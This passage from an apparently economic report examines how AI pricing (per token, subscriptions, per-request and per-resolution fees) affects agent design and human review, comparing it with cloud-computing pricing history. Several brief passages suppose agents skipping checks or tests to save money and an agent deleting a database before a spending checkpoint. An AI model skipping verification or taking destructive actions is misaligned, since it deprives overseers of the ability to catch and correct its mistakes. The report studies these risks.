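These figures fit the idea that less reasoning leads to more human correction, but they can't establish it. In early February, during the "before" period, Anthropic had introduced a system that let the model decide how much to think. A bug that began on March 26 then made the agent discard its earlier reasoning, which caused similar forgetfulness. The logs' estimated monthly API cost also rose from $345 to $42,121, so use of the agent had changed greatly by the end. A useful test would assign effort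 levels at random to similar tasks, then count both the interruptions and the errors that people missed.

### Cheap effort on the steps that check

Low effort can weaken supervision by making the agent check less of its own work. Anthropic warns that low effort can lead Haiku 5.5 to leave out searches and checks, or to finish too soon, when an agent's prompt is long. It doesn't say how often this happens.

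Lowering effort only on the checks saves little. Suppose every tenth turn of the example run on Opus 5.5 is a check, and lower effort cuts the output of each check from 500 tokens to 250. The developer saves about 9 cents, including what it would have cost to store and reread the extra text. Halving the output on all 100 turns saves 87 cents, or 19% of the bill. Developers are therefore more tempted to lower effort for the whole run, which weakens the checks along with everything else. If the weaker checks missed one mistake that took an engineer a minute to fix, that would cancel the saving.

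Anthropic also recommends low effort for simple tasks "such as subagents". Some developers use subagents as reviewers, and applying that advice to every subagent would make those reviewers cheaper but less thorough.

### Changing the level during a run

Developers can now vary the effort level within a run. Anthropic's recent models, including Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5, let a harness change it by adding a message to the conversation, which keeps the cache intact. LiteLLM lists this as a beta feature on Fable 5.1. Changing the setting for the whole request can still invalidate the cache, much as changing the tool list does.

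Using high effort on only some turns costs much less than using it on every turn. Suppose a higher effort level raises the output in the example run from 500 tokens per turn to 2,000, and the harness keeps the reasoning in the history, as Claude Code normally does. Using that level on every turn raises the bill from $4.48 to $9.71, and more than two-fifths of the increase comes from storing and rereading the extra reasoning. Using it on every tenth turn raises the bill to only $4.99.

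A harness could have the agent use those ten turns to prepare for its checkpoints by looking back over its work and explaining its next step to the reviewer. The extra 51 cents would pay for itself if this saved the reviewer about three and a half seconds at each of nine checkpoints.

The same feature makes it easy to economise on thinking where it is needed. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* suggests that a harness could ask for more thought on planning steps and less on "routine confirmations". It adds that wording alone doesn't reliably reduce thinking on Haiku 5.5 or Fable 5.2, and recommends changing the effort level instead. Some confirmations are formalities, but others are when an agent would notice that a command had deleted the wrong file.

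Setting the effort level by how much damage an action could do would be safer, but the harness has to set the level before the model proposes an action. To work around this, the harness could start each turn at low effort and hold any risky tool call, such as a payment or a deletion, until the model has reconsidered it at a higher level. With 120,000 tokens of history and 2,000 tokens of output, this second look would cost about 6 cents on Opus 5.5. A two-minute human review costs $2, so some developers would probably replace it with the second look.

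## What do subscriptions, per-request prices and per-result prices reward?

A developer who pays by the token pays for every turn an agent takes, but many users pay in other ways. A programmer may have a monthly subscription or buy a fixed number of prompts. A shop may pay for a customer service agent only when it closes a case. These arrangements move the cost of a long run from the buyer to the seller, which gives the seller a reason to keep runs short.

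The table shows what one more step costs under each arrangement. The token figures include output and are for the hundredth turn of the example run on Claude Opus 5.5.

| Way of charging | One more turn | One more human message | Handing the job to a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per token | About 6 cents | About 6 cents, for the turn it causes | Token charges stop |
| Subscription | Nothing until a limit is reached | Nothing until a limit is reached | No charge, and the allowance lasts longer |
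| Per request | Nothing | The price of another request | No charge |
| Per result | Nothing to the buyer, tokens to the seller | Nothing to the buyer, tokens to the seller | The seller loses its fee |

The table leaves out the cost of the time a person spends writing the message or taking over the job, which is usually higher than any cost in the table.

### What a flat fee makes free

Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* lists a price of $100 a month for five times the usage of the cheaper Pro plan. The plan limits usage in each five-hour period and each week. Within those limits, a subscriber pays nothing extra for another turn or message.

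The weekly allowance resets at a fixed time, so a subscriber with some left on the last evening has little reason to save it. It is then worth starting an overnight run that has a one-in-twenty chance of producing something useful. A developer who pays by usage would have to decide whether that chance was worth $4.48.

Subscribers who expect to reach their limit have to economise on tokens much as developers who pay per token do, because a run on Monday night leaves less for Friday. A late answer at a checkpoint can also use up some of their allowance, since the model has to process the history again.

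Subscribers can interrupt an agent as often as they like at no extra charge, so a subscription doesn't discourage supervision. But running several agents at once is also cheap, and the more agents a subscriber runs, the less attention they can give each one.

A flat fee can save a heavy user a lot of money. *Analytic next-to-leading-order helicity cross sections for vector-boson production at finite transverse momentum* (2026) reports a particle physics calculation that relied on AI agents on a subscription for about two months. At list prices, the tokens would have cost about as much as the project's main computing campaign, which the paper values at $6,000 to $20,000. Two months of Anthropic's most expensive individual plan, at $200 a month, cost $400.

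### How Anthropic limited continuous use

In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly usage limits that it expected to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. In the announcement, quoted by Willison (2025), the company wrote that some people were running Claude Code "continuously in the background, 24/7". One customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of model usage.

The new limits still left room for continuous use. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul*, Anthropic told most subscribers on the $200 plan to expect 240 to 480 hours a week of Sonnet 4, or 24 to 40 hours of the more expensive Opus 4. A week has 168 hours, so a single Sonnet agent could run nonstop without reaching the limit, while an Opus agent would reach it in a day or two.

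Some Claude subscribers were using their plans to power OpenClaw, an open-source harness that lets people run agents around the clock. *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions* reproduces an email in which Anthropic told them that from April 4, 2026, they would have to pay for "extra usage" to do this. Plans would still cover Anthropic's own Claude Code and Cowork. Boris Cherny of Anthropic explained that "our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026).

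This rule charged users according to which harness they used, whether or not they supervised the run. A subscriber could still leave Claude Code running all night, while someone who read every line of OpenClaw's output had to pay extra. Anthropic has a financial reason to care about the harness, because some harnesses use far more tokens than others for the same work, and under a flat fee the provider pays for the extra tokens.

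In May, Anthropic announced that it would allow outside harnesses again, but with a separate monthly credit (Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026)). Some users called the change "gaslighting" and said they would switch to Codex, and OpenAI offered new business customers two months of Codex free. According to Forrester's *Anthropic's Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers*, the credit would also have covered scripts that run Claude Code with nobody typing. The credit came closer than any of Anthropic's other proposals to putting a price on unattended use.

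Anthropic paused the plan on June 15, according to its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), so scripts and third-party apps still draw on a subscriber's ordinary limits. Within those limits, an unattended script costs nothing extra. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* bars companies that sell agents from running their products on their customers' subscriptions, so these companies have to pay API prices.

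Meanwhile, the size of the allowance kept changing. Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% from May 13 as a temporary promotion (Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026)). It extended the promotion repeatedly, then announced a permanent increase of 25% from September 14. Going from 150% of the old limits to 125% is a cut of 17%, a figure that appears in both Anthropic's announcement and *The Raise That Is a Cut* by the blogger paddo (2026).

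Since October, Anthropic has also included API credits in its larger plans. It lists credits of $100 a month for Max, $200 a month for the $200 Ultra plan and none for Pro. The Max credit would pay for 22 runs like the example on Opus 5.5. These credits gave heavy users a metered allowance in addition to their flat one, whereas the May plan would have moved some of their use onto a meter.

Late that month, Anthropic dropped the five-hour limit for verified Ultra accounts but kept their weekly limit the same, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). These subscribers can now use their weekly tokens in one long stretch, so a large overnight job no longer has to stop when it uses up a five-hour allowance. Those stops were never much of a safeguard, since nobody had to look at the work before the agent resumed.

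A subscriber who reaches a limit can wait or pay. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* explains that further use is billed at standard API rates, up to a monthly spending limit the subscriber sets. The price of another turn can jump from nothing to 6 cents partway through a run. If the subscriber is asleep and has set no spending limit, the run continues at the higher price.

### One price per prompt

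GitHub, Microsoft's platform for storing and sharing code, used to charge for its Copilot coding assistant by the "premium request". It began enforcing monthly allowances on June 18, 2025 (GitHub, 2025). Copilot Pro cost $10 a month and included 300 requests, and Pro+ cost $39 and included 1,500. Each extra request cost 4 cents. A single prompt to a more powerful model counted as several requests.

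GitHub counted only the prompts a person sent as requests, so Copilot could make any number of tool calls without using another request. On July 10, 2025, GitHub extended this to its coding agent, which works in the background, so that a whole session used one request however complex the task (GitHub, 2025). GitHub told customers they could now delegate up to 20 times as many tasks, which implies that some sessions had been using about 20 requests.

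Suppose a developer gave Copilot a job like the example run, on a model for which each prompt counted as one request. The job cost 4 cents if the agent worked through all 100 turns after a single prompt, and 40 cents if the developer sent nine corrections along the way. Under metered pricing, the job costs about $4.48 in both cases, provided the developer replies before the cache expires and the corrections don't add many turns.

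This pricing charged people for redirecting an agent but not for watching it. Typed corrections used up requests, as did each comment that steered the background agent during a session. Asking for a plan before the work began took one request, and each follow-up prompt took another. Clicking a button to approve a command presumably cost nothing, because it is not a prompt.

The extra 36 cents is worth far less than the developer's time. The monthly allowance probably mattered more, because 300 requests would cover 300 jobs without corrections but only 30 with nine corrections each.

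Some developers found a way to keep talking to the agent without using more requests. *Ask Questions* (2026), a guide to reducing premium requests in Copilot, explains that a request lasts until the user can type in the chat again, however many tool calls the model makes before then. A question the agent asks through a tool therefore doesn't end the request. Glama's *Interactive Feedback MCP* describes a tool for this purpose, aimed at users of Cursor, a code editor that also counted prompts. When the model calls the tool, a window opens for the user to type a comment, and the model then continues.

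Claude Marketplaces' *Interactive Feedback* advertises up to 25 times fewer premium calls with a tool of this kind, which 1,700 people had starred on GitHub. Stars show interest rather than regular use, but the workaround suggests that these developers wanted to keep guiding their agents and objected to paying for each message. The price per prompt led them to give feedback during a run instead of sending new prompts. This also let them supervise more closely, since they could comment as often as they liked for the price of one request.

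Under the old system, a long session with Copilot's background agent could still use up more of the customer's computing time, because the agent ran on GitHub's computers and GitHub billed for them by the minute.

### Copilot moves to the meter

By April 2026, GitHub was losing money on some of its heaviest users, so it paused new sign-ups for its Student, Pro and Pro+ plans and tightened usage limits (GitHub, 2026). It said a customer's first few requests now often cost it more than the customer paid for the plan. At the list price for Opus 5.5, three runs like the example would cost more than a month of Copilot Pro.

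Usage limits also changed which habits saved money. GitHub advised customers to run fewer agents in parallel and to have Copilot make a plan first, because planning used tokens more efficiently. Under per-request pricing, planning first had cost extra.

GitHub announced on April 27 that it would charge for Copilot by the token from June 1 (Foley, 2026, *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June*). The main reason it gave was that a quick question and an agent session of several hours could cost the user the same amount (GitHub, 2026). GitHub had been absorbing much of the extra cost of the long sessions and called the old system "no longer sustainable".

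The monthly fees stayed the same, but they now buy credits of equal value, so a $10 Pro plan includes $10 of tokens at API rates. On Opus 5.5, that pays for two runs like the example, or about 450 quick questions with 3,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, which cost about 2 cents each. The old plan allowed 300 of either on a model that used one request each time.

GitHub also stopped letting customers switch to a cheaper model when their allowance ran out, so an agent now stops unless the customer has agreed to pay for more. Business customers got extra credits for the first three months after the change.

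Annual subscribers could keep paying per request until their plans expired, but GitHub raised each model's rate, the number of requests it charged per use. It also priced an automatic code review at 13 requests, or 52 cents at the price of an extra request. A whole session with the background agent still used one request times the model's rate. On a model with a low rate, these customers could pay several times as much to have Copilot check a change as to have it write one.

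Charging by the token gives customers a reason to tell an agent when to stop. GitHub warns that an agent without a stopping point may make extra changes or rewrite unrelated code. Under the old price, customers paid nothing more for that work, though somebody still had to review it. Now, correcting an agent that is heading in the wrong direction can save customers more on tokens than the correction costs.

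A month after the change, GitHub let customers cap the cost of an agent session. *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK* (2026) calls the cap "especially useful for automation, where no one is actively monitoring the agent's work". An automated agent that reaches the cap finishes up and reports back. In an interactive session, Copilot asks the person whether to raise the limit, then continues.

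The cap therefore works as a checkpoint, though its timing depends on spending, not risk. If a person supervising the example run on Opus 5.5 raised the cap by a dollar at each stop, Copilot would stop after turns 30, 54, 74 and 92, with the stops coming closer together as the history grew. But an agent could delete a database on turn 5 for a few cents, before the first stop.

### Metering spreads to business plans

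OpenAI switched business customers of Codex from per-message to per-token pricing, and the coding tool Windsurf replaced its credits with daily and weekly quotas, according to the newsletter *The End Of Unlimited AI*. Anthropic changed its plans for businesses within days of OpenAI. Its new terms cover both Cowork and Claude Code, and companies with fixed allowances have to switch to them when they renew.

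Forrester reports that Anthropic now charges businesses $10 a month for each non-technical user and $20 for each Claude Code user, with no discount on API rates. If an office worker has an agent in Cowork sort through a shared drive overnight, the company therefore pays for every turn on top of the monthly fee.

Some companies had trouble predicting such bills. By May, ServiceNow and Uber had spent their AI token budgets for the whole year, according to Axios. A company in that position has to raise the budget, ration its agents or find out which runs were worth the money. Only the last option requires anyone to look at what the agents did, and even then checking the results may be enough.

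### Paying for solved cases

Sellers of customer service agents often charge for each case the agent resolves. In 2025, Intercom charged 99 cents for each case resolved by its agent, Fin. Zendesk charged customers $1.50 per automated resolution if they committed to a volume in advance, and $2 if they didn't. If the agent passed a case to an employee, the seller earned no fee.

An extra turn costs the seller little. Suppose a conversation starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and adds 500 per turn, of which the model writes 150. On Opus 5.5 with a working cache, ten turns cost about 9 cents and the eleventh costs less than a cent. At Intercom's price, the eleventh turn is worth trying if it raises the chance of closing the case by at least 0.8 percentage points.

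The shop that buys the service also has a reason to avoid handovers. If a case takes an employee ten minutes at $30 an hour, it costs the shop $5, about five times Intercom's fee. The customer is the most likely to want a handover but doesn't set the terms of the contract. A shop that worries about losing customers will want earlier handovers than the seller does, but how much earlier depends on how well it can tell whether late handovers are driving customers away.

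Intercom counted a case as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped or left without asking for more help. A customer who gave up in frustration could therefore earn Intercom the same 99 cents as a satisfied one. A shop could check for this by counting how many people with "resolved" cases came back within a week.

This pricing also gives the seller a reason to ask for broader permissions. An agent that can issue refunds on its own will close more cases than one that needs an employee to approve them. If the approval counts as a handover, the seller can earn up to 99 cents more per case by removing it. The shop would pay for any mistaken refunds unless the contract made the seller responsible for them.

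Paying per result has an advantage for the buyer, because the seller pays for failed attempts. The seller earns more by improving its agent and pays for any turns the agent wastes. This pricing rewards agents that work autonomously, but not ones that take many turns, since the most profitable case is one the agent resolves in two turns without human help.

Evidence on handovers comes mainly from sellers. In late 2025, Intercom advertised an average resolution rate of about two-thirds for its agent, Fin. At 99 cents per resolution, that is about 66 cents per conversation. The rate depends on how Intercom defines a resolution and how difficult its clients' questions are, so it can't show whether the price discouraged handovers. A better test would be to sell the same agent to some shops per resolution and to others per conversation, then compare how often customers reached a person and how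 often they had to come back.

### Why sellers offer a choice of plans

In *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025) study how a provider should charge customers whose needs it can't observe. One customer may have a few valuable tasks and another thousands of minor ones. The paper shows that, under certain assumptions, the provider needs only one number to describe each customer.

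In a simplified version of their model, a customer gets *w* × *x*^σ from spending *x* tokens on a task. Here *w* is the importance of the task, and σ, which lies between 0 and 1, makes each extra token worth less than the one before. If the customer divides a budget of *X* tokens among the tasks in the best way, the total value is *θX*^σ, where

*θ* = (Σ *w*^(1/(1−σ)))^(1−σ)

The sum covers all the customer's tasks. When σ is one half, a customer with two tasks of importance 3 and 4 has a *θ* of 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². So does a customer with a single task of importance 5. The two customers value any token budget equally, so the seller can offer them the same plan.

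The seller still doesn't know any customer's *θ*. If it offered a generous plan at a price that light users would accept, heavy users would buy that plan too. To stop them, it makes the smaller plans less generous than light users would like and charges heavy users more for a large budget. *The Economics of Large Language Models*, a set of slides by the same economists, gives the rule for how far to go. The seller should treat each customer as if their *θ* were only

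*h*(*θ*) = *θ* − (1 − *F*(*θ*))/*f*(*θ*)

*F*(*θ*) is the share of customers at or below *θ*, and *f*(*θ*) is the density of customers at *θ*. Suppose customers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and σ is again one half. The heaviest user gets as many tokens as they would buy at cost. A customer at 0.8 gets 56% of what they would buy at cost, one at 0.6 gets 11%, and customers at 0.5 or below get no plan.

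The seller can charge a fee for access to a budget, which the customer spends on tokens priced at marginal cost, the cost of producing one more. The profit comes from the fee. TSE's *How should AI be priced?* (2026), an interview with Smolin at the Toulouse School of Economics, gives real examples, including prepaid credits, minimum-spend contracts and subscriptions with an added per-token charge. Heavy users pay more in total but can pay less per token.

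API prices look different because the price per token is the same however much a developer buys. Smolin links this to a strategy of maximising total value, which suggests that providers care more about adoption and growth than about immediate profit. He cites as evidence a fall of about 90% in the price of GPT-4-level performance over 16 months.

### Where price lists depart from the theory

A constant price isn't necessarily low, as Google's December price rise showed. Large customers may also not pay the posted prices. Forrester noted that Anthropic's new business plans carry no API discounts, which suggests that some customers used to get them. Surcharges on long prompts also mean there isn't a single rate.

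Copilot's new plans don't give heavy users a discount either. A $10 plan includes $10 of credits and a $39 plan includes $39, so both sets of customers pay the same per token. This is possibly because GitHub resells other companies' models. If it pays close to the API price for them, it has little room to discount. In March, Smolin cited Copilot's fixed price for extra requests as fitting his theory, and a month later GitHub announced the end of that system.

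Anthropic's Max plan costs $100, five times as much as the $20 Pro plan, and gives five times the usage, so the usage itself is no cheaper. But Max also includes $100 of API credits, so a subscriber who would have spent that much on the API anyway gets the rest of the plan for free.

The theory also assumes that a seller can't tell from a customer's total demand which kinds of task they value most. This is hard to believe when some customers run agents. The customers who strained Anthropic's flat fee were running agents in the background all day, so a seller could reasonably guess that a very heavy user is doing the same.

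In Smolin's account, a provider also can't see which tasks a customer spends tokens on. But Anthropic could tell which harness its subscribers were using, at least well enough to set separate terms for OpenClaw. A provider with that information could charge different prices for different uses of the same tokens. Anthropic hosts Managed Agents sessions itself and already stops counting billable time while an agent waits for permission, so it could also tell whether a person was approving those agents' work.

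## Did cloud prices change how software was built?

Companies have rented computers from Amazon and other cloud providers since the 2000s under many pricing schemes, so the record of how developers respond to prices is much longer for cloud computing than for AI agents. Most customers rent virtual machines, each of which is a share of a physical server that works like a separate computer.

### Spare machines at a discount

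In late 2009, Amazon began selling its unused capacity cheaply as spot instances. *Application-centric Resource Provisioning for Amazon EC2 Spot Instances* (Khatua and Mukherjee, 2012) describes the original rules, under which customers bid for a machine, kept it while their bid stayed above the market price, and could lose it without notice. Discounts now reach 90%, and customers typically get two minutes' warning from Amazon Web Services (AWS) or 30 seconds from Google, according to *Simulating Dynamic Cloud Marketspaces* (2025).

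A program that loses its machine loses any unsaved work, so engineers had programs save their state regularly and restart from the last save. They call this checkpointing, but unlike an agent's checkpoint, it doesn't involve a review.

*Reliable Provisioning of Spot Instances for Compute-intensive Applications* (2011) describes programs that saved their state once an hour. Amazon charged for spot machines by the hour and didn't charge for an hour that it cut short. A program that saved at the end of each paid hour therefore never lost work that its owner had paid for. If it had saved at 1:30 and lost its machine at 2:10, it would have lost the paid work done between 1:30 and 2:00. Nothing about the computation makes an hour the right interval, so the billing rule caused the design in this case.

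*Spot Pricing in the Cloud Ecosystem* (2017), a review of research, found that saving a program's state seemed to be the most popular way to cope with interruptions. Programmers already did this to protect long jobs from crashes, so spot pricing gave them another reason to use an old technique. The review covers what researchers designed, so it doesn't show what most companies did.

*Spot-on* (Tung, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports cost savings of up to 86% for a long genomics job run on spot machines with software that saves a program's whole state without any changes to the program. The job took up to 40% less time than it did with the program's own saving method. The shorter run can't explain an 86% saving on its own, so that figure must include the spot discount. Several of the researchers work for a company that sells such software.

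Even so, *Firm Productivity and Learning with Digital Technologies* (Brand, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports that spot machines account for only "a small share of usage". Most customers have not accepted the interruptions, even for a discount of up to 90%. Some of those who have may not have changed their software. At a 90% discount, a short job could restart from the beginning nine times before it cost as much as one run on an ordinary machine.

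It isn't clear whether spot pricing favours long jobs or short ones. AWS replaced bidding with smoother prices in 2017. *Simulating Dynamic Cloud Marketspaces* reports that average prices then fell and that long-term users gained more than users with short jobs. *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* (2025) reports that prices mostly rose, and recommends spot machines for small, independent jobs because losing one does little harm.

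### Paying by the millisecond

With serverless computing, a developer uploads a small program, called a function, and the provider runs it whenever a request arrives. The developer pays nothing while the function is idle. *A Penny a Function*, a 2023 paper on cloud costs, explains that the price usually depends on running time in milliseconds and the amount of memory the developer chose.

Serverless computing costs more per second than an ordinary server. *Getting to the Bottom of Serverless Billing* (Lin, Ma and Shahrad, 2025) compares Lambda, AWS's serverless product, with a similar virtual machine that cost 41% as much per second. At those prices, running a function nonstop for 30 days costs $59.70 on Lambda and $24.56 on the virtual machine. If the function is busy for only a tenth of that time, Lambda costs $5.97 and the virtual machine still costs $24.56. The two cost the same when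 the function is busy for just under ten hours a day.

*A Holistic View on Resource Management in Serverless Computing Environments* (2021) recommends serverless functions for low or uneven demand and virtual machines for heavy demand. A company with a steady workload therefore has a good financial reason to use ordinary servers, although list prices don't show how many companies have switched because of it.

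AWS charges for each millisecond a function runs, plus 20 cents per million calls, and the call fee rewards using fewer, larger functions. For a function with the default amount of memory, that fee equals the price of 96 milliseconds of running time. In a large set of records from Huawei's cloud, the average function ran for 58 milliseconds. At AWS's prices, the fee for calling such a function with default memory would exceed the charge for running it. Splitting one function into ten would add $1.80 in fees per million jobs.

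Functions do tend to be short, but providers also limit how long they can run. In 2021, the limit was 15 minutes on AWS and nine minutes on Google. Developers would have had to keep their functions short whatever the price, so the evidence shows only that short functions and fine-grained billing arrived together.

Developers also miss obvious savings. Lin and colleagues analysed 66 million requests in the Huawei records and found that about 88% used less than half of the memory set aside for them. Under AWS's billing rules, customers would have paid, on average, for 3.7 times as much memory as they used. Some of this waste is hard to avoid because AWS ties processing power to memory, so a developer who needs more of one has to buy both.

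Most providers charge for waiting as well as for computing. A function that spends 20 seconds waiting for a language model's reply costs as much as one that spends 20 seconds calculating. AWS has also charged for a function's start-up time since August 2025, but it keeps idle functions ready for five or six minutes. A function that receives a request every four minutes can usually avoid this charge, much as an agent can avoid paying to refill a five-minute cache if its reviewer replies before the cache expires.

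Lin and colleagues also found a way to avoid some charges. Microsoft's Azure charged for the time a function spent answering a request, but kept its computer running at full power for a few minutes afterwards. A short request could start a background task that ran free during those minutes. They built a working version, which shows that a billing rule can make an odd design save money, but not that companies adopted it.

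### Fees for moving data out

Cloud providers usually let customers bring data in for free but charge them to take it out. Several told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority that they generally use the same equipment in both directions (*Appendix Q*). This suggests that charging in only one direction was at least partly a commercial choice.

These fees, known as egress fees, give customers a reason to keep their programs and data with the same provider. In the CMA's *Appendix O*, a customer with a lot of stored data says it had "operated around" the fees by keeping related projects with one provider. Another used AWS's own backup service, although it lacked some features the customer wanted, because sending the data to an outside service would have cost too much. Both customers gave price as their reason, which is fairly direct evidence that the fees affected how they arranged their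 systems.

Other customers hardly noticed the egress fees. One said they had never exceeded 0.5% of its monthly bill, and customers cited technical difficulties more often than fees as a reason not to switch. But the CMA warns that the fees may have led customers to limit how much data they move between clouds. A customer with low egress charges might not care about them, or might have designed its whole system to avoid them.

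The EU's Data Act, which took effect in January 2024, limited what providers could charge customers for switching and will ban those charges from January 12, 2027. By mid-March 2024, Google, AWS and Microsoft had stopped charging departing customers anywhere in the world for transferring their data out, according to the CMA's *Appendix N*. If these egress fees had been the main obstacle to switching, many more customers should then have switched.

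The waivers' conditions made this a poor test. Customers had 60 days to leave, and Microsoft required them to cancel all their subscriptions. *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* (Hogg and Bulla, 2026) argues that the waivers had little practical effect because companies usually move slowly and take only part of their data. It also cites a European Commission report that put one-time transfer costs at less than 1% of yearly cloud spending. The CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025) found that fewer than 1% of customers switch each year, but called egress fees a key commercial barrier, particularly for smaller customers and those that store a lot of data.

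Charges for regular transfers between clouds probably matter more to software design, because customers pay them repeatedly. *The digital decade and its transformative impact on cloud* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the Data Act still lets providers pass on the cost of these transfers. Computer Weekly reported that Google chose to make them free, while TechRound reported that Microsoft charges for them at cost.

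In March 2026, AWS and Microsoft agreed to lower their fees for regular transfers in the UK and to give departing customers at least 180 days of free transfers. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) said that the effect on customers' choices "remains to be seen". By October, both companies had dropped their switching fees, but customers still faced obstacles. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud switching* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the CMA's next requests concerned logins and software that can move between clouds. Growth in data traffic between clouds since the fees fell would be better evidence that price had limited it.

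### Paying in advance

Cloud providers also give discounts to customers who commit to using their services, typically for one or three years. Once a company has paid for a machine, switching it off saves nothing. An engineer who makes a program twice as efficient may not save the company any money until the commitment ends, unless the machine has other work to do. Similarly, a Claude subscriber with allowance left on the last evening of the week saves no money by leaving it unused.

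Many customers don't take these discounts. Vantage (2025), which sells tools for managing cloud costs, reported that half of its customers' spending on AWS virtual machines was still at the full on-demand price.

Some discount agreements cover a company's total spending instead of particular machines. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, found that these discounts can lower customers' costs but also encourage them to use a single cloud (*Cloud services market study final report*). The CMA agreed that the discounts can influence where customers run their programs, but concluded that they don't currently harm competition. Neither finding shows that prepaid customers run more programs than they need.

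Brand and colleagues measured waste directly, using records from more than a billion virtual machines rented by nearly 100,000 firms. They counted a machine as wasteful if its owner never really used it, or if its peak workload over a week would have fitted on a smaller one. Total computing use would have fallen by 21% if every firm had been as efficient as the firm at the 80th percentile, and by 35% if every firm had been as efficient as possible.

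These totals don't separate prepaid machines from those rented on demand, so they can't show that commitments caused the waste. Brand and colleagues mainly blame how companies are organised. Engineers who rent the machines may have no personal reason to save money, and some departments use computing that the IT department doesn't know about. Firms were 33% more efficient after a year of experience and kept improving until they had four years of it.

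Other estimates of waste are much higher. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, linked 83% of its customers' spending on containers to idle resources (APMdigest's *The State of Cloud Costs 2024* (2024)). That figure probably includes some spare capacity that companies keep for busy periods, which Brand and colleagues exclude.

Many firms paid by the hour for cloud machines that they left running and never used, which gives some reason to doubt MPT Solutions' claim that engineers skip checks because each one adds a visible charge. People may respond to a charge only if they see the bill and have a reason to reduce it.

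### Do the same lessons apply to agents?

Spot customers had a strong reason to make their software more reliable, because when the cloud provider took back a machine, the program stopped and its owner lost time and money. But a developer who removes human review from an agent's work may see only lower bills and faster results. A mistake that a reviewer would have caught might not appear for months, and it might harm somebody outside the company. The spread of programs that survive interruptions is therefore weak evidence that developers who cut back on human review will find new ways to supervise agents.

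Tools built for spot machines could still make supervision cheaper. Software that saves a program's whole state would let a harness shut down an expensive container during a review, even in the middle of a large computation, and then resume from the same point.

Autoscaling is the nearest cloud precedent for unattended agents. A company writes rules in advance, such as adding machines when the existing ones get too busy, and the provider's software applies them without human approval. Paying by the minute makes this worthwhile because a company saves money whenever it gives up a machine it doesn't need. But autoscaling also depends on being able to start a machine within seconds, so pricing is only part of the explanation. People still control the system through its rules and a quota on total capacity, though most companies can get a quota high enough for their busiest periods.

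Those rules are much easier to predict than an agent. An autoscaling rule adds a machine when a number passes a threshold, whereas an agent can open a large file, repeat a failed test or start several subagents, each of which adds to the bill. A developer can respond to a price rise by changing the harness, but the agent may not behave as intended, as Park and colleagues found when they told GPT-6 Luna to group its tool calls.

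An agent also has less information about costs than the engineers in Brand and colleagues' study. The model has no information about prices or spending unless the harness puts it in the context. A developer could give the agent a budget, but unlike a cloud server, an agent can decide to do less checking when money is short. It might save money by skipping a test as easily as by avoiding a pointless search.

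The CMA's warning about egress fees applies to caching too. If a company pays almost nothing for expired caches, its reviewers may answer quickly, or its developers may have removed the checkpoints where late answers would have cost money. The bill would look the same in both cases, so researchers would need to know how many checkpoints the agent had before and after a price change to tell them apart.

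Any effect of API prices on how agents are built may take years to appear. Cloud customers took four years to learn to use virtual machines efficiently, even though they paid a simple charge for each unit of time. AI prices can change within months, so developers may have little time to redesign their agents around one price before it changes.

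## How strongly do developers respond to AI prices?

Economists measure how strongly buyers respond to a price by its elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity they buy for a one percent change in price. Suppose a company buys 100 million tokens a day at $1 per million, and the price falls by 10%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the company buys 5% more tokens, and its daily spending falls from $100 to $94.50. With an elasticity of 2, it buys 20% more and spends $108. With an elasticity of one, its spending hardly changes. (Economists usually put a minus sign in front, because people buy less when prices rise.)

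An elasticity above one can also produce the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases its total use. If engineers halve the computing power needed for each token and the price halves too, total computing use rises only if developers buy more than twice as many tokens.

### Buying the same model from another seller

Most of the public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one API. It publishes how many tokens each model processes. Its customers are mostly app developers who want to switch models easily, so they probably respond more to prices than large companies with long contracts do.

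The effect of price is hard to measure by comparing different models, because better models tend to cost more and also attract more customers. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing sellers of the same model. Anyone can download an open model's parameters, which lets many companies sell access to the same model at different prices. The comparison covers only open models, because closed models such as Claude and GPT cost almost the same from every authorised seller.

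From 32,539 daily observations, Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.55 when they compared all models and sellers, and 1.08 when they compared sellers of the same model. Their preferred estimate, 1.11, also accounts for lasting differences between sellers, such as reliability, by tracking how a seller's usage changes when its price moves relative to its rivals' prices for the same model. The range of error around that estimate is about 0.7 to 1.5, so the true elasticity could be above or below one.

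Even a precise estimate of this kind would be of little use for predicting how total demand responds to price. Suppose two companies each sell 100 million tokens a day of the same model. One cuts its price by 10% and gains 11 million tokens a day, all from the other. The elasticity of demand for its tokens is 1.1, but developers' total use hasn't changed. Demirer and colleagues make the same point and conclude that a Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run. They don't rule out a larger response over several years, since companies take time to decide what to use AI for.

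Some of the switching may not involve a developer. When a customer doesn't choose a seller, OpenRouter's software picks one, partly based on price.

The study also used records from Microsoft's Azure cloud, whose customers include more established companies. In a typical month, more than half of these companies used only one model, and most of the others had over 90% of their usage on a single model. The elasticities come only from the OpenRouter data and don't appear in the abstract of the later *Journal of Economic Perspectives* version, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis.

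### Choosing between models

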